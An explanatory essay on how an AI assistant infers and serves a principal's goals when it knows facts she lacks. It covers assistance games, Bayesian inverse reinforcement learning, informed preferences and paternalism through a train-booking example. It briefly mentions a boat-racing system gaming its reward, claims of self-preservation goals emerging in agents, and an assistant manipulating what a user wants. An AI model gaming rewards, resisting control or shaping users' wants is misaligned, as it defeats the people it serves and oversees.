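# Learning and serving a principal's goals when the assistant understands the principal's situation better

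## A principal who knows the goal and an assistant who knows the situation

Research on AI assistance studies how a computer system, the assistant, can act well for a person, the principal, when it does not fully know her aims and has to infer them from what she says and does. Most of the theory comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and it borrows from economics and the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty. Much of it assumes that both sides have the same information about the world and that only the principal knows her aims. In practice, an assistant with access to live timetables or a company's server logs will often know more of the facts than the principal, and she may order something that will not get her what she wants. Whether the assistant then serves her best by obeying, asking, telling her or doing something else depends on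 what each of them knows.

A principal has a meeting in another city at noon. She tells her assistant to book the 9:00 train, which the timetable shows arriving at 11:00. Overnight the railway diverted that train, and it will now arrive at 14:00. Only the assistant has seen the notice. A coach leaves at 9:15 and arrives at 11:40, but she did not ask for it because it is cramped.

What she ordered was a seat on the 9:00. What she believes is that the 9:00 will get her there in time, and what she wants is to be in the room at noon. The order came out of the other two: given her aim and her picture of the railway, the 9:00 was the sensible choice. Her aim is in order and so is her reasoning. The belief is false, and the order is bad because the belief is. (The word "wants" has several readings of its own, since a preference she states today may differ from the one she would hold with the facts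 in front of her.)

The assistant has only her order, and perhaps her calendar, so its task is harder than it looks to a reader who has been told her purpose. Suppose the calendar shows the noon meeting and also that a colleague she rarely sees is travelling on the 9:00. If she is making the trip mainly to travel with that colleague, the diversion hardly matters and booking her a seat on the coach would be a mistake.

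The principal knows the goal, which the literature writes as θ, and the assistant has to infer it. But the assistant knows more than the principal about the situation, written s, meaning the facts that determine an action's outcome.

Theorists have worked far more on what the assistant doesn't know about the goal than on what the principal doesn't know about the situation. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, call the human "the informed agent", and their assistant observes only the human's actions. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that earlier analysis let both sides observe the whole state of the world, and study what changes when each sees only part of it. Under their exact test, the assistant has no private information if everything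 it observes could be worked out from what the principal observes. The diversion notice is private information, because the principal couldn't reconstruct it from anything she has seen. The principal's limited knowledge of the situation is also a good reason to have an assistant. In the customer-service example of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the human takes part because she cannot pick out the better options on her own.

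### How this differs from the economist's principal-agent problem

The word "principal" comes from economics, where the difficulty is different. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and make some decisions on the principal's behalf. If both pursue their own benefit, there is good reason to think the agent will not always act in the principal's interest. The principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, which economists call bonding. Some loss to the principal usually remains, and Jensen and Meckling define the cost of the relationship as the sum of monitoring, bonding and this residual loss.

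A human travel agent who earns commission on rail tickets but not on coach tickets fits this account. He has a reason to keep quiet about the diversion, but a bonus for getting the client there by noon might persuade him to mention it.

The models of AI assistance remove that motive, because the assistant's only aim is the principal's reward, whatever that turns out to be. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note that the agents in economic models are people, who "intrinsically have their own desires", whereas an artificial agent goes wrong because it lacks information about what the principal wants. If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. Such an assistant takes no commission but may still book the 9:00 because it does not know that noon matters, and offering it a bonus would not change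 that.

Economists already recognized that conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, as LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. If both parties have the same information, a principal can in theory write a contract that gets even a self-interested agent to act as she wishes. But an agent with identical incentives can still act against her wishes through ignorance. According to *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), there is no direct alignment problem when the goals coincide, the link from goals to actions is clear, and everyone knows that link perfectly. The diverted train violates the last condition, because the principal is wrong about which action leads to her goal.

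How closely real systems resemble the loyal assistant in the models is disputed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, grant that an AI system and its designer share a goal "in principle", but the system acts on the reward its designers stated, which can differ from the one they meant. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled the targets without ever finishing the race. They regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable. When the stated and intended rewards differ, the system's interests again conflict with the designer's. An assistant rewarded for carrying out every order to the letter would do well by booking the 9:00 and gain nothing by mentioning the notice. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues for modelling AI agents as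 economists model people, with both unequal information and misaligned goals, because better reward signals have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging.

The shared reward is therefore an idealisation, though a useful one. It isolates the difficulties that would remain even if the assistant were completely loyal. An assistant with aims of its own has these difficulties and others.

### States, rewards and policies

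In these models, a state s describes the situation at a given moment, such as whether the 9:00 is running normally. An action a is something a player can do. A reward function R(s, a; θ) gives a number for how good action a is in state s for someone whose goal is θ. The train example has two possible goals and two possible bookings, with the following rewards.

| Goal (θ) | 9:00, running normally | 9:00, diverted | Coach |
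|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the meeting by noon | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Travel with the colleague | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern they show is realistic. While the train runs normally, the 9:00 is the best booking under either goal, so the assistant doesn't need to know which goal the principal has. Once the train is diverted, the best booking depends on the goal.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each circumstance. When a decision has consequences over many steps, the usual measure of a policy is its expected sum of rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means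 that the present state holds everything relevant to predicting the next one. In an MDP the decision-maker sees the state, so a policy is a map from states to actions, and a computer can find the best one efficiently.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision-maker does not see the state directly. It receives observations that depend on the state, such as a notice from the railway, and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for solving POMDPs from operations research into AI. The decision-maker can forget what it saw and did as long as it keeps the belief, and an optimal policy can map beliefs to actions. But the best policy is much harder to compute than in an MDP.

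The theory of assistance treats the principal's goal as a part of the state that the assistant cannot see. Learning what she wants then becomes the same kind of problem as learning another hidden fact, such as whether a train is late. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) warns that although a learner can recover the facts of the environment with enough data, it cannot determine the goal from any amount of data unless it also assumes something about how goals show up in behaviour.

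When both gaps are present, the assistant cannot see the goal θ and the principal cannot see the notice. Emmons and colleagues note that finding the best pair of policies for such a game is NEXP-hard in general, which rules out any efficient general method. If the goal is the only information that one side has and the other lacks, the problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP. This simplification helps explain why so much of the theory leaves out the principal's ignorance.

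*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), like the earlier literature, assumes that both players know the probabilities with which situations and goals arise. The principal can therefore lack information about her situation, but she can't be wrong about how likely each situation is. Suppose both sides put the chance of a diversion at 2% before any notice goes out. If she wants to be at the meeting, the 9:00 train is worth 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 to her and the coach is worth 3, so ordering the train is correct given what she knows. It stays correct until the chance of a diversion reaches 25%. If the train is diverted, she has had bad luck. Someone convinced that this railway never diverts trains would instead hold a false belief, and a model that starts both sides from the same probabilities can't represent her.

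### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

To learn a goal from an order, the assistant needs a model of how goals produce orders. Most work uses Boltzmann-rational choice, which allows for mistakes. The probability that the principal picks an option is proportional to exp(β × value), so better options are likelier and bad ones remain possible. If the assistant instead assumed that she always picks her best option, a single mistake would prove to it that she has some other goal. The parameter β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option.

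Let β be 1, and suppose the principal is certain that the 9:00 is running normally. Her choice then depends on the values she believes the options have. If she wants to be at the meeting, the train is worth 4 to her and the coach 3, and she orders the train with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³), about 73%. If she wants to travel with the colleague, the values are 4 and 0, and the probability rises to about 98%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two values, multiplied by β. In this model, people make more mistakes when less is at stake, which is plausible enough for trains and coaches, but the model doesn't account for someone who errs because she has the facts wrong.

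Bayes' rule turns these probabilities around. It says that the probability of a goal after an order is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of that order under that goal:

P(θ | order) = P(order | θ) × P(θ) / P(order)

Suppose the calendar leads the assistant to put 80% on the meeting and 20% on the colleague. The overall probability that she orders the 9:00 is then 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.78. After hearing the order, the assistant puts 0.8 × 0.73 / 0.78, or about 75%, on the meeting, only slightly less than before. Either goal would have led her to order the 9:00, so the order is weak evidence of which one she has.

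The assistant can choose by averaging over the goals. If the train is running normally, the 9:00 scores 4 whatever she wants. If the railway has diverted it, the 9:00 scores 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average and the coach scores 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. If these are the only two actions available, the best policy is to book the 9:00 when it is running normally and the coach when the railway has diverted it. A real assistant could also ask her why she is travelling, or tell her about the notice and let her choose again. The choice also depends on the 80% that came from the calendar. If the probability that she is going to the meeting, given her order, were below 4/7 (about 57%), the 9:00 would score higher on average even when diverted.

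### Value learning, assistance games and CIRL

Value learning means inferring a person's goal from her behaviour, orders or feedback in order to act on the estimate. The Bayesian calculation above is a simple example. The best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour.

In an assistance game, a principal and an assistant can both act and receive the same reward, but only the principal knows the parameter θ that determines it. The assistant learns about θ because doing so can earn it more reward, without a separate instruction to learn. The principal also has a reason to act in ways that make her goal easier to infer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with autocomplete coding tools, which predict the user's next step, whereas a good assistant would do something that complements it.

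An assistant in any assistance game can use value learning as its method of inference. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, is the special case in which both players see the whole state and only θ is hidden. The diverted train is not a CIRL game, because the principal had not seen the notice. If she had seen it and chosen well, she would have asked for the coach, assuming she wanted to be at the meeting.

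## Orders, stated preferences, informed preferences and interests

An assistant that books the coach when the principal asked for the 9:00 is serving something other than her words. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers aligning AI with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. After the diversion, these do not all lead to the same booking.

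| What the assistant serves | Meaning | Booking after the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The action she told it to take | The 9:00 |
| Stated preference | What she says she wants | The 9:00 if she said "the train, not the coach"; the coach if she said "there by noon" |
| Revealed preference | What her past choices favour | The 9:00, if she has always taken it |
| Informed preference | What she would want for herself if she knew the relevant facts | The coach for the meeting; the 9:00 for the colleague |
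| Interest | What is best for her | Possibly neither |

If the assistant carries out the principal's order, she will arrive two hours after the meeting starts. According to Gabriel, technical researchers largely agree that AI systems should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way. The usual warning is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The principal's problem is different, because the assistant can understand her order perfectly, including her intention to travel on the 9:00. That intention is misinformed, so a better grasp of language won't help her.

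Her stated preference may be about a means or an end. She could sincerely have said either "I'd rather take the train than the coach" or "I need to be there by noon", but only the second would still have held the next day. An assistant that heard only the first is hardly better off than one that heard only the order.

Economists try to avoid such accidents of wording by inferring preferences from choices. Suppose she has made this trip ten times, always on the 9:00, and it always ran normally. Her choices show that she prefers a comfortable seat and an 11:00 arrival to a cramped seat and an 11:40 arrival. They don't show whether she would still prefer the comfortable seat if it meant arriving at 14:00, because she has never faced that choice. To learn her goal from her bookings, the assistant also has to know what she believed when she made them.

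Behaviour can be a poor guide to what a person wants, even when the facts are plain. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit a person's circumstances, as when someone long deprived stops wanting more. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues give the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. They built an agent that infers motives from several days of observed computer use, and tried it with 12 people on 35 tasks. Its proposed actions met the participants' underlying needs better and were just as useful in the moment. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an assistant can serve a person's underlying needs,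 rather than just follow their habits, without becoming less useful.

Serving her interest goes further still. Suppose her messages show that she has slept badly for two weeks and could join the meeting by video. Staying at home might be best for her, even if she knows all this and still wants to go. Gabriel sees this target as attractive because an assistant devoted to her interests would at least not help her harm herself. But an act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, so he adds a last candidate, values, meaning what the assistant morally ought to do. For example, if the coach is full, the assistant should not cancel a stranger's seat to make room for her.

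### Mistakes about means and disagreements about ends

If the assistant shows the principal the diversion notice, she will give up the 9:00 herself, provided she is going for the meeting, because she was wrong about how to achieve her own goal. If it shows her a record of her sleep, she may not change her mind. She already knows she is tired and cares more about the meeting, so there is no missing fact that would persuade her.

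She learns from the notice that she is in the diverted-train column of the reward table for the train example. Her goal determines the row, and the notice cannot change it. David Hume held that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, and Gabriel infers that an assistant serving informed preferences could still serve harmful ones. Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that ends themselves can be rational or irrational. On their view, someone who devotes her life to counting blades of grass is irrational however much she knows. Gabriel thinks this view is too contested to build on. It would also be risky in an assistant, which could treat any disagreement with the principal as a flaw in her reasoning.

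The line between means and ends is less sharp for facts that people learn by experience. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet love it at the first bite, an example from Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Tasting it gives her a new thing to want for its own sake, rather than correcting a belief about how to reach an aim she already had. The train is an easy case because a timetable only corrects that kind of belief.

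### The ideal adviser

Philosophers developed the idea of informed preference to explain what is good for a person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, starts from the premise that what is good for someone depends on what she desires, because attempts to define the good independently of desire have failed. The simplest version of this view counts anything she desires as good for her, even a drug whose long-term effects she doesn't know.

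So a second premise restricts the theory to the desires she would have if she knew the facts. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) is the classic statement of this view. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy.

Besides having the facts, the principal has to understand them, know what the options would be like to live through, and reason correctly from her aims to the means. A third premise is that she does all of this, but the improved person may be very unlike the original. Shemmer imagines a labourer with no schooling whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's preferences for this evening have little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

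Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), therefore adds a fourth premise, that the informed self is to act as an adviser. He describes a person A and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons without error. A+ considers what he would want A to want if he found himself in A's actual position. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ has no use for more information because he already has it all, but he may well want A to seek some.

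In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, but would still want him to drink them. The clear fluids correspond to the cramped coach in the train story. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus's wish reflects those facts but doesn't make the fluids good for him. On Railton's theory, an informed preference and an interest are therefore much the same. Gabriel lists them separately because by interests he means goods such as health and security, which a well-informed person might still turn down.

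### Objections and replies

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that the idea of a fully informed adviser is incoherent, because to compare two lives the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. In Rosati's example, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her paper, a person chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating each life takes a certain sort of character, and an adviser able to appreciate both would have no character of her own from which to prefer one. Sobel considered an adviser who lives the lives one after another. If she remembers the earlier lives, she does not experience the later ones as the real person would, but if she forgets each life before the next, she is left with separate verdicts that may conflict.

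*Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs Sobel's argument, replies that the argument requires an adviser who never errs. An adviser who only needs to be roughly right can work with incomplete knowledge, as people do when they compare ice creams.

Rosati also doubted that a person has to care what her adviser wants. For example, someone may freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel empathy to grasp the hurt this causes, but she may have none herself, and so may not care what the adviser wants. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motives include her ideals, so a tactless person who would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to her adviser.

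Shemmer argues that the theory is circular. The adviser's wishes show what is good for the person only if the adviser wishes her well, but wishing her well means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory is meant to define. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account faces a similar dilemma: either it gives the person no reason to heed the adviser, or it is circular.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why a theory based on desires should use improved desires instead of the ones people actually have. He argued that charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, there would be nothing for it to get right. Sobel, who had come to defend the informed-desire view, answers with the example of someone tasting ice creams. Cleansing her palate between flavours gives her a more accurate idea of each, and her liking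 can still be what makes one of them her favourite.

Most of these objections hardly matter for an assistant with a railway notice. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts on which the adviser knows everything, and not to those with a more limited standard of information. Reading the notice doesn't change the principal's character or tastes. Railton himself starts from small changes, such as Lonnie learning what milk would do to him, and admits that extrapolating to complete knowledge depends on "a big 'if'", namely that the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end. The objections do apply in full when someone asks an assistant which career to choose.

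Even a small change leaves the assistant some discretion, because it decides which facts count as relevant. From the diversion notice alone, it predicts that she would want the coach, but if it adds a forecast that the meeting will achieve nothing, it may predict that she would want to stay at home.

### When acting against an order respects her will

The classic case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the onlooker may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

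Mill would let an onlooker forcibly stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge only if there is no time to warn him and the harm is certain. If the harm is only possible, the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the onlooker should warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children and people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think properly.

The diversion notice is certain enough. If the principal is asleep and the last coach seats are selling, an assistant that reserves one for her resembles the onlooker, at least if it is right about the meeting. If she is awake, it should tell her. Suppose instead that the notice had given only a 30% chance of a diversion. If she is going for the meeting, the coach would still be the better bet, since 30% is just above the 25% threshold. Mill would still leave the decision to her. The assistant's estimates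 may leave out how much she minds a cramped seat or the risk of being late.

Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows others to stop a person from harming herself when her choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or to stop her briefly to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows others to override a competent adult's voluntary choice for her own good. Ignorance of a crucial fact can make a choice nonvoluntary. For example, a man who crosses a bridge without knowing it is unsafe has not chosen to fall.

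An assistant that holds the booking for five minutes while it sends her the notice stays within soft paternalism. If she answers "I know, book the 9:00 anyway", soft paternalism no longer justifies refusing, even if the assistant never learns about the colleague. Refusing to book any trip because she needs sleep would be hard paternalism from the start. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing, and they try to avoid hard paternalism by distinguishing consented guidance from technocratic imposition. A user may authorise a system to hold her to her own longer-term goals, but nobody else should set those goals for her. By that standard, the assistant could protect her sleep if she had asked it to.

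### The precedent of medical surrogates

Families and doctors face a version of the assistant's problem when a patient can no longer decide for herself. Under the substituted judgement standard, whoever decides for her tries to make the decision she would make if she could. Under the best-interests standard, they choose what would be best for her, weighing factors such as pain, the chance of recovery and quality of life. Best interests is the usual fallback when nobody knows what she would have wanted. In England and Wales it is the main legal standard, although the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

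Substituted judgement requires an informed preference, since the surrogate has to combine the patient's goals with a diagnosis the patient may never have heard. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report their 2006 meta-analysis of how well surrogates do this. In the 16 studies they pooled, researchers described a situation to patients, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked whether they would want a given treatment. Surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the predictions were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

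Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the same meta-analysis found 79% accuracy for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% for those involving dementia. Prediction was worse when the patient had to imagine becoming a very different person, which is also where the objections to the ideal adviser are strongest.

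When people predict what someone else would choose, one likely source of error is that they rely on their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life choices for themselves and predict their partner's. They mostly predicted that their partner would choose much as they themselves had.

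Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on what most people want, which uses no knowledge of the individual patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. On a subset of mostly easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient for years gave the surrogates no measurable advantage there.

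All these figures come from hypothetical questions, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, so they don't carry over directly to bookings. Still, suppose an assistant's guess that the principal is travelling for the meeting has a 68% chance of being right. That is above the 57% or so at which the coach becomes the better booking on a diverted day, but about one time in three the coach would separate her from the colleague she wanted to travel with. Unlike a surrogate, an assistant can usually ask the principal. It may also know the facts better than a surrogate does. *Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* reports that roughly 50–70% of surrogates poorly understand the patient's treatment.

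### The case against preferences as the target

The discussion so far assumes that behind the order is a preference for the assistant to serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this assumption preferentist and argue against it. The assumption is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% did not define or describe values. They gathered the papers by following citations from four works on training models with human feedback, a method built on preferences, so the 82% may overstate how common this is in the field as a whole.

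Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference only ranks options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from reasons and values. If an assistant knows only that the principal prefers the train to the coach, it can't tell whether she still does when the train's arrival time changes. To work that out, it needs to know that she cares about punctuality and, somewhat less, about comfort.

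People also lack preferences between some options. A person deciding whether to stay in a democracy and risk poverty, or emigrate to a secure life without political freedom, may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. A single reward function would have to rate one option higher or rate both the same.

Preferences also change over time, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that informed preferences are only a partial solution because they deal with changes that come from learning facts. People also take up new ways of life, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones. If a system serves whatever a person wants at present, it can succeed by changing what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues similarly that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a system that respects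 people's agency looks no different from one that shapes their wants. For example, an assistant could pass this test by persuading the principal that she likes coaches.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the ideal of a good assistant, whose standards everyone affected would negotiate. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants, and puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when they conflict. It also respects other people. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and does not pretend to know which is best.

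A defender of preferences can first answer the complaint that rewards cannot express enough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that a reward function can represent revealed preferences, informed preferences or other targets, and can encode any desired behaviour if it is allowed to depend sometimes on history as well as the present state. The paper acknowledges that rewards may not be the best way to encode norms. This answer also leaves open which behaviour to encode.

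The defender can also point out that the critics keep much of the view they criticise. Their good assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and they accept preference matching for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another. One of their examples is travel planning, where people trade time against comfort. Both sides would want the assistant to find out whether noon matters and, if it does, to favour the coach.

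The alternative has its own difficulties, because somebody has to decide what good assistance is. *Position* (2026), which also rejects preferences as the target, objects that negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. It calls for a fixed moral minimum first, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people actually have.

The two camps differ most over hard choices such as emigration. A defender might say that wanting to make such a choice oneself is another preference, and that an assistant that gave it proper weight would also explain the options and let the person decide. That may be true, but a defender who turns every standard of good assistance into a preference has largely accepted the critics' standard, and still needs to explain which preferences should prevail when they conflict.

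## Inferring the goal of someone who may be mistaken

Whatever aim behind the principal's order an assistant ought to serve, it has to infer that aim from what she says and does. As in the first train calculation, value learning starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before she gives the order. It then uses a model of how goals produce choices to update the prior by Bayes' rule.

A calendar can supply a reasonable prior over the principal's goals, and the last step is arithmetic. Modeling how she chooses is the hard part when she may be mistaken, because her goal affects what she orders only through her beliefs. An assistant that gets those beliefs wrong can infer the wrong goal with great confidence.

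### Inverse reinforcement learning

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Ng and Russell gave the first formal statement of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the search for the reward function behind observed behaviour, in 2000. Some engineers use IRL only to copy a skilled demonstrator, so the inferred reward doesn't have to match the demonstrator's real aims as long as the copy performs well. An assistant needs to know its principal's real aims because it has to act in situations where the principal's habits are no guide.

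Most IRL methods use one of three models of choice, described in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022). In the first, the person always chooses optimally. In the second, she is Boltzmann-rational. In the third, she maximises "causal entropy", meaning she seeks reward plus a small bonus for keeping her choices random.

Even with the right model of choice, behaviour is rarely consistent with only one reward function. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so ambiguity about scale is harmless. Ambiguity about outcomes that never happen while the assistant is watching is a bigger problem. If the 9:00 train has no chance of arriving at 14:00 on ordinary days, the principal's bookings on those days fit any reward for arriving at 14:00. Two reward functions can therefore imply the same bookings on every ordinary day but different bookings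 once the railway diverts the train.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of settling on one. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it in this form:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ [ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)) ]

D is the list of observed choices, each a state s and the action a that the person took there, and the product runs over this list. The sum runs over every action b she could have taken in s. Q*(s, a) is the total reward under R that she can expect if she takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. Each factor is the Boltzmann-rational probability from the first train calculation, with long-run value in place of a single reward.

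There are usually too many reward functions to check one by one, so programs sample them at random, drawing likelier ones more often. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that planning for the average reward function in the posterior gives the smallest expected loss, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes. Averaging over the two goals had the same effect in the train example. Recent methods keep this structure. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a prior with a likelihood based on Q*, and adds a step in which the learner chooses where the next demonstration starts, for instance to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible.

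To compute Q*, the learner has to know what each action leads to, and it normally uses its own knowledge. An assistant that uses the diversion notice to compute Q* therefore assumes that the principal has read the notice too.

### The train order under two assumptions

The earlier calculation assumed the principal was certain that the 9:00 was running normally, whereas standard IRL would assume she knew about the diversion. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Her goal is either "arrive by noon", with a prior of 0.8, or "ride this train", with a prior of 0.2, which covers the case of the colleague. She orders whatever looks best to her nine times out of ten, a rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

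If she knows about the diversion, someone who wants to arrive by noon would order the 9:00 only by mistake, with probability 0.1. Someone who wants to ride that train would order it with probability 0.9. After the order, the assistant calculates:

P(noon | order) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

Now suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that she trusts the timetable. If she does, she orders the train with probability 0.9 under either goal. If she wants to arrive by noon, the overall probability that she orders it becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she wants to ride the train, the probability is 0.9 whatever she believes.

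P(noon | order) = (0.8 × 0.82) / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.656 / 0.836 ≈ 78%

The same calculation also updates the assistant's view of what she believes:

| Goal | Belief | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive by noon | Trusts the timetable | 72% | 77.5% |
| Arrive by noon | Knows of the diversion | 8% | 1.0% |
| Ride this train | Trusts the timetable | 18% | 19.4% |
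| Ride this train | Knows of the diversion | 2% | 2.2% |

The order nearly rules out the possibility that the principal both wants to be there by noon and knows that the train won't get her there, so the chance that she has seen the notice drops from 10% to about 3%.

With the rewards from the first train example, the coach is the better booking on a diverted day if the probability that her goal is "arrive by noon" is above 57%. An assistant that puts this probability at 31% books the diverted train, and one that puts it at 78% books the coach, although both heard the same order and started from the same prior. The assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of her beliefs, because a 25% chance that she hasn't seen the notice is enough to make the coach the better booking.

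More data makes the first assistant worse. Suppose she orders the 9:00 for three different dates in one sitting, and the railway has diverted all three trains. The first assistant, which assumes she knows about the diversions, puts the probability of "arrive by noon" at about half a percent. An assistant that allows a 90% chance that she trusts the timetable for all three dates keeps the probability at 78%.

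Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this in 2022. If the learner is wrong about what the person thinks her actions lead to, none of the three standard models guarantees a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. They expected that a learner who was nearly right about her beliefs would get nearly correct results, but left the question open. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found, however, that a very slight error in the model of how a person chooses can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

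### Inferring beliefs and goals together

An assistant can infer the principal's beliefs along with her goal. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program that does this and also allows for people who change their minds as a temptation gets closer.

Each hypothetical person in their model has a utility for every option and a set of beliefs, which she updates by Bayes' rule as she sees more. She may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient she is. She may then take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, a preference she will reverse when day 30 arrives. A "sophisticated" person foresees this reversal and a "naive" one doesn't. The program goes through combinations of utilities, beliefs,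 impatience, naivety or sophistication, and random noise, and calculates how well each explains the person's moves.

The test cases are walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One walker sets off on the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut store on the way, as a naive person who prefers the café on reflection would. A second walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids that donut store, as a sophisticated person would.

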